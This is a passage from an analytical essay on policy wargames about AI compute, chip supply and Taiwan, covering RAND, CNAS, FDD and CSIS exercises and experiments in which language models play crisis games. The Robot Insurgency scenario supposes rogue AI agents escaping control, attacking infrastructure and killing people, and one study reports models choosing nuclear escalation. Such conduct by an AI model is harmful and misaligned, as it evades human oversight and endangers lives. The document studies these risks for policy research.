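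By October 2025, RAND had run 52 of these exercises using nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours, according to Girven, one of the researchers. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

The designers write both turns in advance, so the players' decisions in the first turn do not change what happens in the second. No team represents China, and nobody has a compute score to protect. A player who proposes a blockade or a ban on chip exports never finds out whether it would have worked. This makes the exercises a poor guide to how a fight over chips would develop. But the rules don't push anyone towards such a fight, so the exercises are a better test of whether officials think of chips without prompting.

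### Rogue agents and the Taiwan Strait

Smith and colleagues report on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. A cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and the government cannot tell who is responsible. A week later the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

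Taiwan came up for military reasons. The players said that if China had launched the attack, it would be an act of war, and the United States should pre-empt Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. They saw that they could not easily do both. Players in all four runs wanted a back channel to Beijing, set up before any such crisis, for dealing with a rogue AI.

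They also discussed data centres, mostly as a source of danger. They considered isolating any that the attackers might have compromised. In the second turn, they discussed counterattacks ranging from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Chips and export controls do not appear in the findings, which is unsurprising because a ban on selling chips would not stop an AI that is already running on other people's computers.

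In one run, all eleven players were current or former government officials, while in another, nine of the twelve were junior analysts. The conclusions about attribution and cooperation with China are more convincing because they appeared in all four runs despite these differences.

Players in other scenarios focused on other subjects. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises in which 119 participants faced a pandemic caused by the accidental release of a virus that AI had helped create. They debated whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them, and they wanted better biological surveillance most. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) draws on 26 games about severe economic disruption, in which the concerns included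 social legitimacy and economic stability. Girven also listed a Cyber Surprise scenario among those due for a report.

The method has produced similar results with Europeans. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, ran it with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, who played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks, and the ministers had some leverage over its developer. They lost it in the second turn, when an equally capable competing model appeared with open weights, which anyone could download and run. Withholding chips would have restored little of that leverage, because running a copy of a finished model takes so few chips.

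In all these exercises the designers chose the crisis, which largely determined what participants discussed. The absence of chips from a discussion about a pandemic is weak evidence of how important they would be in a race between two countries. Two Moonshots is the scenario where one would most expect a dispute over chips.

### Two Moonshots

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of this scenario. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company asks for direct government support after crossing a performance threshold that it says represents AGI.

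The players debated what was holding AI companies back. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulations, and they looked for ways to give the companies access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. The published takeaways do not mention chips, export controls or Taiwan.

Compute was still indirectly part of the discussion, since capital pays for chips and data centres, and energy rules affect how soon a data centre can start work. But as far as the takeaways show, the players treated compute as something the United States could build more of at home, not mainly as something to keep from China. The scenario described a race with China and gave the players every opportunity to bring up chips, so this is evidence against the idea that chips must become the centre of any dispute as AGI approaches.

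This evidence is not conclusive, because a short list of takeaways leaves out most of what people said in six meetings. Some players recommended actions "to counter China's AI progress", which could include export controls or sabotage, but the takeaways give no details. The players also represented only the United States, whose companies have the best access to advanced chips. A group playing China's leaders might have ranked chips first.

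The Chinese programme would depend on the supply of chips as well as money. Dean's forecast puts the cost of owning and running one H100-equivalent in 2026 at about $20,000, so $200 billion would pay for 10 million. If China's share of the world's compute stayed at 12%, it would gain only about 2.6 million that year, so it would have more money than it could spend on chips unless it found a new source of them. According to Predd and colleagues, the players recognised that they had to judge whether the programme's timetable was realistic. That would have depended partly on how many chips China could obtain.

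The players disagreed most clearly about what would happen if China reached AGI first. Those who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing normal government procedures. They were also more willing to consider measures that would help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of America's lead in return for an understanding with China.

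A similar fear motivated the "bad loser" attacks in Intelligence Rising, some of which targeted Taiwan's chips. In Two Moonshots, it led players towards investment, faster decisions and unspecified action against China. The belief that being first confers a lasting advantage may therefore cause more conflict than the scarcity of chips does. Compute may become a target when attacking it looks like the easiest way to stop the leader.

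## Games about the loss of Taiwan's chip output

In the games described so far, Taiwan's chips were one of many things players could fight over, but other games start with the loss of those chips. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, ran a game in 2021 about a sudden halt at TSMC. By August 2022 RAND had run an exercise about a Chinese quarantine of Taiwan, and in 2025 another think tank ran one about the island's fuel supply. In all three, the world could lose Taiwan's chips, or lose influence over who gets them, without an invasion. American players then had few good responses, partly because of the designers' choices.

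### Two months without TSMC

CNAS's *When the Chips Are Down* (2022) describes an online game in which 30 participants from government, industry and civil society formed three teams, representing the United States, China and Taiwan. CNAS wanted to know how China might gain influence over Taiwan's chip industry without going to war, and how Washington and Taipei could counter it.

The scenario begins in January 2025, after a political crisis between the United States and China over American support for Taiwan. Three TSMC factories halt production when engineers discover that the code for making the most advanced chips is corrupt. They can't tell whether a software failure or a cyberattack corrupted it. The halt lasts two months and causes a worldwide shortage of leading-edge chips.

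The teams then played four turns, each representing a year. For every action, a team named a target and an intended effect. The Chinese team could, for example, launch a cyberattack on the air filters of a TSMC factory to spoil its newest chips. CNAS staff decided which actions succeeded and adjusted five measures: public support for each government, the level of technology in each country, the financial health of companies, chip production and chip demand.

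The Taiwanese team tried to make everyone depend on TSMC. It hoped the United States would protect Taiwan for its chips as it once protected the Persian Gulf states for their oil, according to extracts from the full report in Zafar's *TSMC Chip Production Disrupted For Two Months In Imaginary Simulation Studying Competition*. It also wanted China to keep buying from TSMC, which would hold back Chinese chipmakers and give Taipei some leverage over Beijing.

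The Chinese team relied mainly on money and trade. It offered access to Chinese markets, subsidies for joint research and incentives for foreign engineers, and it bought stakes in TSMC and ASML to get preferential access to chips. It also kept up restrictions on Taiwan's farm exports and tourism. It used military power only to support these measures or to distract from its long-term strategy.

The American team assumed that Taiwan would go along with its plans. It tried to negotiate shared technology and leading-edge factories outside Taiwan, but the talks failed and relations suffered. It also wanted to evacuate Taiwanese chip engineers to the United States. The Taiwanese players resisted because they feared a brain drain, as Barnes (2022) reported in *How the Computer Chip Shortage Could Incite a U.S. Conflict With China*.

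CNAS concluded that neither Washington nor Taipei could stop Chinese coercion alone, and that China could exploit their disagreements. In a summary of its recommendations, CNAS (2022) urged American officials to plan across agencies for pressure short of war, focus on areas of cooperation with Taiwan, and talk more with other governments and the chip industry. In the full report, CNAS also warned Washington not to expect Taiwan to move much of its most advanced production abroad. Martijn Rasser, one of the report's writers, nevertheless told Barnes that production would have to spread out in the long run, in return for stronger security guarantees.

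The rules contributed to some of these conclusions. CNAS gave joint actions a better chance of success than solo ones, so the failure of solo American efforts, which "really fell flat" according to Becca Wasser, who helped design the game, is unsurprising. The Chinese team's reliance on pressure short of war is also unsurprising, because CNAS had set out to study such pressure. The quarrel over engineers and factories is more informative. CNAS gave the teams different objectives, but the players had to discover how badly those objectives clashed. However, CNAS ran the game only once, and a different group might have reached a deal.

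Global Taiwan Institute's *In the Taiwan Strait, Semiconductors are Secondary* (2022) makes the more basic objection that chips are not central to the conflict over Taiwan. China's leaders regard unification as the end of an unfinished civil war and a central promise of the Communist Party. Both beliefs are much older than TSMC, founded in 1987, as is the defence treaty the United States signed with the government on Taiwan in 1954. The article argues that Xi Jinping would almost certainly not accept Taiwan's permanent separation in exchange for a reliable supply of advanced chips. It also criticises CNAS for not explaining how pressure short of war would give China control of the factories, since people in Taiwan would still have to make the decisions Beijing wanted.

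This is a good reason to doubt that chips alone would cause a war. They could still affect when a crisis happens and what form it takes, and a crisis that begins over sovereignty would stop chip output just as effectively.

### A quarantine and two responses to it

RAND's exercise begins with such a crisis. *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* (Martin, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) describes three groups of players, drawn from the US executive branch, Congress and industries that depend on semiconductors. The facilitators separated the groups to imitate the poor communication between them in real life. They showed each group a diagram of the decisions ahead, with some suggested responses, and then brought everyone together to compare plans. The facilitators announced what China, Taiwan and America's allies did, as no players represented them.

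In 2025, China demands that Taiwan accept political and economic unification. Chinese military and paramilitary forces begin inspecting all ships and aircraft entering or leaving the island. Beijing calls this a quarantine, presenting it as law enforcement within China rather than a blockade, which is traditionally an act of war. Most goods still get through, but China forbids Taiwan to export high-end chips to the United States because it fears Americans will use them in new weapons.

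In the peaceful version, Taiwan's leaders agree to unification after a year of national debate. Chinese troops occupy the island, and officials take over TSMC without interrupting production. China's share of the world's high-end logic chips, the processors that do the calculating, rises from 2% to 43%, and China now makes more than 90% of the most advanced ones. After many skilled Taiwanese flee and Western companies stop sharing their designs, the players have to decide what to do.

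The government players saw a serious threat to national security and wanted strong, immediate action, including restrictions on sending American designs to the factories. The industry players wanted to carry on as before. Many of them already did business in China, and they considered hasty action by Washington a greater danger than TSMC's new owners. They opposed making it easier for Taiwanese engineers to emigrate to the United States because they wanted Taiwan's workforce to remain stable. They accepted that they would eventually need other suppliers.

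The two sides were thinking about different periods. A company with no other source of chips would suffer immediately from a boycott, while Beijing's power to set prices and choose customers would grow over years. Martin and colleagues thought the government's fears were justified, but found that none of the measures it proposed would have reduced the country's dependence in the near term.

This version is generous to China about chip production. McCallion (2022), in *Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan*, argues that China could not restart production after invading Taiwan, because the United States and its allies would cut off vital inputs. They could do the same after a peaceful takeover, though the companies that sell those inputs might resist, much as RAND's industry players did. Martin and colleagues also acknowledge that the loss of designs and skilled workers could reduce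 output.

In the contested version, Taiwan refuses to unify but doesn't fight. It asks the United States not to intervene, expels all foreign troops and stops exporting high-end chips to anyone, hoping to satisfy China without singling out the United States. China responds by cutting off nearly all of the island's fuel imports. Basic services continue, but large factories close and chip output falls to zero. Taiwan threatens to destroy the factories if China invades.

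This time industry and government largely agreed. Companies that had wanted the US government to stay out of their business now wanted it to decide who would get the remaining chips, a degree of intervention the country had not seen since the Second World War. None of the players considered central planning a good solution, but once there were too few chips for everyone, each company had more to fear from an uncontrolled scramble than from government allocation.

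Many players were surprised by how much the United States depended on Taiwan. Some suggested stockpiling chips or recycling old ones, but Martin and colleagues considered both impractical because high-end chips are usually designed for one product. For example, a processor made for a Google smartwatch cannot run an Apple Watch.

### Three bad options

By the end of both versions, Martin and colleagues saw only three options for the United States. It could accept China's demands and effectively abandon Taiwan's autonomy. It could build other sources of chips and endure years of lower economic output, possibly a depression. Or it could go to war, which would also disrupt the world economy.

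They estimated that the United States and its allies would need two to five years to replace Taiwan's chip-making capacity, even on optimistic assumptions about equipment, permits and workers. China might build factories faster, but they had not studied how long China would take to reproduce Western machinery. China would also suffer, because customers in a depressed world economy would buy fewer of its goods. These are informed judgements, since RAND did not calculate the damage to each sector of the economy.

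The designers excluded war, so the exercise cannot show whether players would have chosen it or how it would have ended. Some players began looking for military responses immediately, even in the peaceful version. If players had been free to use force, Taiwan might have remained independent but suffered terrible losses, or China might have backed down before the shortage became severe. Excluding war usefully made players face economic problems that a military game might have skipped, but it also made surrender and economic depression look like the only alternatives to war.

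RAND's players could not test military measures short of war, such as escorting merchant ships through a quarantine. They also could not find out whether economic pressure would change China's mind, because no one played China.

A simulation by the Schar Strategic Gaming Project at George Mason University included teams for China, the United States, Japan and Taiwan. The Chinese players were too confident that Washington and Tokyo would back down, and they became increasingly aggressive. Political leaders often overruled their military teams. A quarantine that one side intends as limited pressure may escalate.

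Martin and colleagues at RAND recommended spreading chip production beyond Taiwan, which would have undermined the Taiwanese team's strategy in the CNAS game. Those players believed that American dependence on TSMC made the island safer. The RAND researchers thought this dependence made Taiwan more vulnerable, and that the United States and its allies would be more willing to support Taiwan if doing so did not threaten their own economies.

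### Cutting off the fuel

RAND's facilitators simply announced that China had cut Taiwan's fuel. In the summer of 2025, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that favours a tougher policy towards Beijing, and a research centre at Taiwan's National Chengchi University ran an exercise that examined how that might happen. It had five teams: China, Taiwan, the United States, Japan, and a group representing Australia, Britain and the European Union.

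Taiwan imports about 98% of its energy, according to FDD's *Chinese Coercion of Taiwan's Energy Lifelines* (2025). Liquefied natural gas generates almost half of its electricity, and the island can store only a few weeks' supply. If gas imports nearly stopped, the electricity grid would lose about half its capacity. Taiwan would then have to choose whether to power homes and hospitals or chip factories.

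In the opening scenario, the Chinese team put pressure on Taiwan without announcing a blockade. It spread rumours of blackouts, interfered with the computers that control the grid and quietly encouraged Qatar, a major gas supplier, to delay some shipments. Coast guard ships patrolled around the island. Each step was small, deniable and easy to reverse, so no other government felt compelled to act.

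Taiwan's players warned important customers that the pressure could cause chip shortages. The warning might get the United States involved, but it could also damage Taiwan's reputation as a reliable supplier, and the Chinese team could call it "economic hostage-taking". The American players offered to send gas within 24 to 72 hours in return for Taiwanese investment in the United States.

FDD then explored two continuations. In one, the United States sent warships to escort gas tankers, with help from Japan and Australia. Taiwan had already halved electricity generation and suspended most industrial use of power, and its players expected export industries to close by the seventh day. Representatives of the chip industry warned of lasting costs. The planners judged that prompt escorts would probably defeat the Chinese campaign, although a collision between warships could start a larger conflict.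 Players thought a halt in chip production was the most likely trigger for wider intervention.

In the other continuation, the United States and its allies issued a statement and refused to provide escorts. Taiwan's coast guard tried to bring in up to two coal ships and one gas tanker a day, and the government rationed industrial power. Washington threatened new sanctions and restrictions on technology exports, but China still had the advantage at the end. The American team's only specific energy plan was to prioritize gas for chip manufacturing, which left Taiwan's households exposed.

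The escorts matter because RAND had ruled out this kind of response. But FDD's comparison is not a fair test of them, because the designers decided in advance whether the United States would intervene, and the Chinese team chose not to fight the American navy. A Chinese government that considered unification a matter of national survival might be less cautious.

Before planning their responses, the players rated the ways China might apply pressure. Taiwanese players generally considered their country less vulnerable and more resilient than the foreign players did. They were less worried, for example, about phishing attacks on energy companies and about Chinese ships "accidentally" colliding with gas tankers. FDD calls this underestimation, but the ratings show only that the groups disagreed. The Taiwanese players included energy specialists, who may have known more about how the system would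 cope. Alternatively, the Taiwanese players may have been too used to Chinese pressure to see the danger.

FDD recommended more storage, more varied suppliers and a restart of Taiwan's nuclear plants. It also suggested that TSMC sign its own long-term contracts for American gas, which would give Washington a commercial reason to keep the tankers moving. Such contracts would help the factories only if the tankers could reach Taiwan and the government let TSMC keep the fuel.

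### How long the lights stay on

CSIS studied the problem in much more detail. It ran 26 wargames of a blockade and published the results on 31 July 2025. It used "blockade" to mean any Chinese effort to stop sea traffic to Taiwan with ships, submarines and aircraft, whatever its legal status (Small Wars Journal, 2025). The possibilities ranged from coast guard officers boarding merchant ships to attacks on Taiwanese, Japanese and American forces (Overt Defense, *What If China Blockaded of Taiwan?*, 2025).

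CSIS used computer models to calculate the blockade's weekly effects on Taiwan. Players saw the results and made new decisions, for up to 20 weeks. CSIS's *Report Launch* also presents a case in which no ships got through. If Taiwan had moved away from coal and nuclear power and relied heavily on gas, its electricity supply would drop to 20% by the eighth week. Larger inventories and other preparations would make the supply last longer. Chip factories could therefore close within weeks even if no missile hit them, and how quickly they closed would depend on energy decisions Taiwan had made years earlier.

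Taiwan's officials and experts have also examined this problem. Domino Theory's *War Game Tests Taiwan’s Resilience* describes an exercise set in 2030 that included energy shocks and financial panic. Chung's *Taiwan warned of widening ‘resilience gap’ in civil defences* reports that experts at a two-day exercise in Taipei in 2026 called for a new energy strategy and described existing preparations as "too romantic". AsiaOne's *Inside Taiwan's nightmare scenario* (2026) reports that more than 370 government and military officials took part in an exercise that began with a blockade and an earthquake and ended with a full-scale invasion.

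### What has changed since the older games

CNAS and RAND both set their crises in 2025, and neither crisis happened. Some of their assumptions are also out of date. CNAS assumed that the United States and China would both remain heavily dependent on Taiwan for leading-edge chips. Huawei now has a separate supply chain for its AI chips, so China would lose less than the CNAS players supposed if TSMC stopped production. The Taiwanese team's plan to keep China dependent on TSMC would also be harder to carry out, at least for AI chips, because Washington now limits what TSMC can sell.

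Chip production in the United States has advanced further than the failed talks in the CNAS game suggest. TSMC's factory in Arizona produced wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips in October 2025. But David Feith, a former technology official at the National Security Council, told a forum that the wafers still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging (Taipei Times, 2026). He rejected rumours that the United States would stop needing Taiwan within 18 months. A blockade would therefore stop some American-made chips too, unless packaging plants elsewhere could take over.

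RAND ran its exercise while Congress was debating the CHIPS Act, which subsidises American chip factories. Martin and colleagues doubted that the act's $39 billion in incentives would soon give the United States better options in a crisis. The Arizona wafers suggest that they were right at least about packaging, although the factory now works.

Concern about shortages has also shifted toward AI chips. In 2021 carmakers were short of ordinary chips, and the CNAS game measured demand from customers of every kind. By May 2026, according to CNAS (2026), company leaders consistently named manufacturing capacity for AI chips as the main limit on new computing power. A Broadcom executive said TSMC was reaching the limits of its capacity. If Taiwan's output were lost, there would be little spare production anywhere to replace it.

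### When the shortage is of AI compute

RAND's players worried about running out of chips for hospitals, phones, cars and weapons. The damage from a shortage of AI compute would build up more gradually. A carmaker without chips soon stops making cars, while an AI company keeps its existing data centres and only stops adding computing power. If the world's computing power would otherwise have kept growing at the recent rate of 2.5-fold a year, a two-month halt like the one in the CNAS game would leave it about 14% lower. Over the two to five years that RAND allowed for replacing Taiwan's output, the shortfall would reach 84% to 99%, though such rapid growth is unlikely to last that long.

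RAND's objection to stockpiles is also weaker for AI chips because a smartwatch processor suits one product, while the same data-centre chip can train or run many companies' models. The installed chips are in effect a stockpile already in use, and a government could ration them by reassigning them from one company to another. It would then have to decide whose models get to run. It would deal with far fewer companies than in RAND's contested version, but each would have much more to lose.

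In RAND's exercise, a chip shortage made everyone poorer, including China, which gave Beijing a reason to keep chip supplies going. But *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that an invasion of Taiwan would harm the West's ability to develop and use AI much more than China's, because China has invested so heavily in its own chip factories. A government that cares mainly about prosperity would avoid such a crisis, but one that fears its rival's AI might accept a large loss if the rival lost more.

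A full blockade would still hurt China's economy, since it would cut off chips for cars and phones as well as those for AI. Because China has less compute, any relative gain would also take time. RAND's exercise opened with a narrower measure, in which China let most trade continue and banned only the export of high-end chips to the United States. RAND's designers gave new weapons as the reason, but fear of American AI would be an equally plausible one. A narrow ban would avoid much of the damage to China's own economy if Taiwan obeyed it and Washington did not retaliate.

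TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session of Intelligence Rising in Paris in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator ruled that this made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. China has less to lose by stopping production of the chips once it can no longer buy them.

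## Whether the rules of the games produce the dispute over compute

Players fought hardest over compute in games where the rules or the opening scenario drew attention to it, and said little about it in exercises that did not score it. One would expect this pattern if the rules produced the dispute, but the games also differed in who took part, whether players could use force and who decided the results. None of the published accounts compares the same game with and without a compute rule.

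### Six designs compared

| Game | How it represents compute | Who plays | Is war allowed? | What decides the outcome | Was compute the main dispute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | Part of a research score, later a separate rule | Two governments and two companies, often played by people in AI or training for it | Yes | Facilitator's judgement and dice | Contentious in most games, and China's leading motive towards Taiwan in about a third of recent ones |
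| AI Futures exercise | Shares of the world's compute, which affect how many AI copies can run | Governments, companies, safety workers and the AIs | Yes | Unpublished rules | Important, but players mainly fought over a pause and control of AI |
| Day After AGI | No score | American officials only | Players can recommend it but not carry it out | A second turn written in advance | No |
| CNAS game | Measures of chip production and demand | The United States, China and Taiwan | Military moves were possible, but the subject was pressure short of war | CNAS staff | Yes, for chips of all kinds |
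| RAND quarantine exercise | A chip supply that the facilitators cut | American government, Congress and industry | No | Facilitators' announcements | Yes, for chips of all kinds |
| FDD exercise | Chip factories that need scarce electricity | China, Taiwan, the United States, Japan and a group of partners | Yes, but China's team chose not to fight | Two continuations set by the designers | No, energy was |

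The table leaves out the CSIS and Schar games, which were mainly about the military crisis around Taiwan.

The CNAS and RAND quarantine games provide little evidence about whether players would fight over chips unprompted, because both began with a crisis over Taiwan's chips. The games in the first three rows are more useful. Compute mattered a great deal in the two where a team could gain or lose it, but it hardly appears in the published takeaways of Day After AGI, which did not score it.

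However, Intelligence Rising and the AI Futures exercise also had a Chinese team and let players attack each other, while Day After AGI did neither. Because the compute score, the Chinese team and the freedom to attack appear together, the table cannot show which of them matters.

Six designs are too few to separate these influences. Suppose a design has five features that are either present or absent: a compute score, a Chinese team, freedom to attack, a facilitator who rules by judgement, and an opening crisis about chips. These features can combine in 32 ways. Estimating a baseline and a separate effect for each feature would take all six designs, leaving none to show how much results vary by chance. Running one design 43 times, as the facilitators of Intelligence Rising did, shows how people behave under its rules but not how they would behave under others.

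The same scenario can also end in opposite ways. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes a Taiwan Strait crisis game in which a human team and OpenAI's GPT-4 separately ran the American response. The China team backed down against the human team, which was quick to threaten force. Against the more cautious GPT-4, it attacked the islands of Kinmen and Matsu to prepare for an invasion of Taiwan. This is weak evidence that caution invited the attack, because there was only one game of each kind and the China team had heard some of the human team's discussions.

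### Did the score cause the attacks?

A sceptic can explain the attacks on TSMC by the game's design, without assuming anything about real governments. The compute score shows players what to collect, and any delay can lose a team the prize for reaching RTAI first. Because the game names Taiwan, players also know where to attack. Gruetzemacher and colleagues themselves call Intelligence Rising implicitly zero-sum, meaning that players tend to treat one team's gain as another's loss.

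Small design choices affect play. In *Wargames as Data*, Reddie, Booth and colleagues (2023) found that players of their nuclear game SIGNAL treated a large country at the top of the map as Russia and the region to its west as Europe, although the map had no such labels. A map that names Taiwan gives players a much stronger hint. Reddie and colleagues also warn that players given real countries may caricature them instead of thinking through the problem.

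Players raised compute before it had its own rule, both in the free-form games and when a participant asked for the separate mechanism. This disproves the strongest version of the objection, that nobody would have thought of chips without a score. It is much weaker evidence against the more plausible version, that a score makes fights over chips more common or more violent, because the designers did not count how often compute came up in the free-form games or led to an attack. The participant's request is weaker evidence than the free-form games, since compute may already have been part of the score for research capacity.

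In Intelligence Rising, researchers were scarce and counted towards a team's score, just as compute did, yet the facilitators report no invasion to capture them. The scoring can therefore explain why players wanted compute, but not why they invaded to get it. The more likely reason is that the chips came from factories on one island near China, which is a fact about the real world rather than a rule of the game. However, the facilitator's rulings on captured factories also affected whether an invasion was worthwhile.

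### Four purposes of policy games

The objection is hard to settle partly because the designers had other purposes. Elizabeth Bartels, who designs national security games, divided policy games into four types in a 2020 dissertation, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise:

- **System exploration** games draw out experts' ideas of how a problem works and how it might develop.
- **Alternative conditions** games change the circumstances and compare the decisions people make.
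- **Innovation** games look for new options.
- **Evaluation** games judge what players do against a standard.

*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) distinguishes the types by whether the game is meant to help people understand a problem or deal with it, and by whether research on the problem is at an early or a mature stage. System exploration and innovation games belong to the early stage, and the other two types belong to the mature stage.

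Only an alternative conditions game is designed to support a causal claim, such as "a compute score makes attacks on TSMC more common". A system exploration game can suggest how a score might lead to an attack, but without a comparison it cannot show that the score caused the attack. An innovation game can produce a response nobody had considered, such as TSMC signing its own gas contracts. An evaluation game can show whether players handled a blockade well by some standard, but not why the blockade happened.

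Intelligence Rising is mainly a teaching game, and its facilitators later used it for something close to system exploration. The CNAS and Day After AGI games were partly searches for options, since their organisers wanted to know what governments should prepare. RAND's quarantine exercise, FDD's exercise and the AI Futures games come closer to comparing conditions, since each had two versions. But several circumstances differed between the versions, and the organisers did not randomly assign separate groups to them.

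There are good reasons to design games this way. Reddie and colleagues argue that designers have to trade off realism, player engagement and usefulness for analysis. Players' freedom in Intelligence Rising keeps them interested, but the more options they have, the more games a researcher needs to run before a difference between two versions is meaningful. Replacing Taiwan with a fictional island would remove the hint that the name gives players, but also much of the history that would affect a real decision.

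Games cannot settle some of the argument over compute. Bartels wrote in War on the Rocks in 2017 that games suit some questions and not others, and recommended combining them with modelling and exercises. A game can show how people respond when a facilitator announces that a blockade has slowed AI research by a third, but finding out whether a blockade would really do so requires data about chips.

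### Experiments that changed one thing

A few researchers have run wargames as experiments. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 national security experts and divided them into 48 teams. Each team advised the American president during a 2026 confrontation near the Taiwan Strait between a US carrier group and Chinese maritime militia boats. The researchers randomly told some teams that a new AI-enabled weapon was highly accurate and others that it was not. They also varied how well trained the weapon's crew was.

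Neither difference had a detectable effect on the teams' choices. In the second move, the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and each team faced a China that wanted either to escalate or to keep the status quo, again at random. This difference did affect the teams' decisions.

The experts responded much more clearly to their opponent's behaviour than to the details of the weapon. A compute score might also matter less than game designers suppose. But there were only 48 teams, about 24 on each side of a comparison, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect.

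Researchers have begun to use language models as players because large samples of people are expensive. Lamparth and colleagues had models play the same crisis, with 80 simulated games for each set-up. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. Describing every player as a "strict pacifist" or an "aggressive sociopath" made no significant difference to how any model played, which suggests that these models, now old, are poorly suited to studying how different people would play.

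Hogan and Brennen did find an effect of this kind in an open-ended game, where players wrote their own moves. Language models played the leaders of two fictional countries, Azuristan and Crimsonia, which disputed a province. Each game lasted a single move representing a year, and the researchers ran each combination of leaders 20 times.

| Leader of Azuristan | Leader of Crimsonia | Games with armed conflict |
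|---|---|---|
| Dove | Dove | 1 of 20 |
| Dove | Hawk | 4 of 20 |
| Hawk | Hawk | 14 of 20 |

Hogan and Brennen caution against taking the exact rates seriously. The "hawk" leaders also had instructions to pursue a national goal even if it meant starting a war, so the experiment changed the players' objectives more than their personalities.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) varied resources and objectives separately in a game where AI players led two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, in a border dispute. The players avoided war in the first version, and again when Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they say they cannot tell whether the objective or something else about their design explains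 why their results differ from earlier studies.

A deadline may have a similar effect. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. Payne scored their actions on a scale where 450 meant using tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 meant all-out nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the numbers. The median of GPT-5.2's highest score in each game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one, while Claude's was about 850 either way. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other differences between the scenarios may explain part of the change.

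If these results apply to people, the victory conditions in Intelligence Rising are a more likely cause of the attacks than the compute score. A race to RTAI gives players an explicit objective, and a rival's progress works like a deadline. Giving Red more weapons made little difference until Red had something to win. This explanation also fits Two Moonshots, where players who thought being first would be decisive were more aggressive, even though nobody had a score.

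It is doubtful, though, whether results from models apply to people. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six recent models the same briefings and choices as groups of graduate students in four simulations, one of them about the United States, China and Taiwan. The models made the same choice as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. Each choice had three to six options, so picking at random would have matched the students 17% to 33% of the time. By the second round, the models matched the students hardly more often than chance, and they agreed with one another less.

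### An experiment that would answer the question

The most direct test would be to run one scenario in two versions and randomly assign groups of players to each. Teams in both versions would read the same facts about chips, data centres and TSMC, but only one version would show them a compute score for themselves and their rivals. The facilitator would use the same hidden calculation in both, so that losing a shipment of chips slowed research by the same amount and the versions differed only in whether teams saw the score.

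Players should not know what the experiment is about, and Taiwan and TSMC should have their own teams. The facilitators would know which version they were running, so they would need written rules for deciding the results of a blockade or an invasion. Afterwards, people who did not know which version a group had played would read the transcripts and record whether any team used force, a blockade or sabotage to seize chips or deny them to a rival. They would also note when someone first mentioned compute, because a score might lead players to mention it sooner without causing more attacks.

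The researchers could vary the objective in the same games. In each version, half the groups would have the goal of reaching RTAI first, and the other half would have no set objective. Every game would then provide evidence on both questions.

| | Reaching RTAI first wins | No set objective |
|---|---|---|
| **Compute score** | Closest to Intelligence Rising | Tests the score alone |
| **No compute score** | Tests the prize alone | Neither |

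The main difficulty is running enough games. Attacks over chips happened in roughly a third of recent games of Intelligence Rising. If a third of games with a score had such attacks, and a tenth of games without one did, researchers would need about 48 games of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If the rate without a score were a sixth, they would need about 105 of each. With 24 of each, the scale of the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, researchers could expect to detect a difference only if the score caused nearly all the attacks.

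At the average length of an Intelligence Rising game, 96 games would take about 450 hours, more than twice as long as its three facilitators spent running games in four years. A shorter game that covered only the turn in which a rival nears RTAI would take much less time, though players would have less time to become invested in their roles. Language models could first play thousands of trial games to find the versions most worth testing with people.

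If attacks were equally common with and without a score, the scarcity described in the briefing might still be causing them. A third version could test this by spreading chip production across ten countries and changing nothing else. If players then stopped attacking chip factories, the concentration of supply would be a more convincing cause than the score. The Hoover Institution, which runs wargames and collects their data, says the games help explain people's choices but do not predict what will happen in a crisis. So even a clear result would describe only the players, and governments might still choose differently.

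## Formal models of why a compute gap can lead to conflict

The attacks by runners-up in Intelligence Rising fit a general political science theory of why governments attack rivals that are pulling ahead. Applied to AI, the theory suggests that a lead in compute is most dangerous when the other side expects that lead to cause a large and rapid shift in power.

### Why a bargain should exist

War destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over. Suppose two countries dispute something worth 1 in each period, such as control of a region. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would reduce what each receives by 0.05 per period. Each can therefore expect 0.45 per period from fighting, so both would prefer any division that gives each side more than 0.45. Even entirely selfish governments should make such a deal, so a theory of war has to explain why they sometimes don't.

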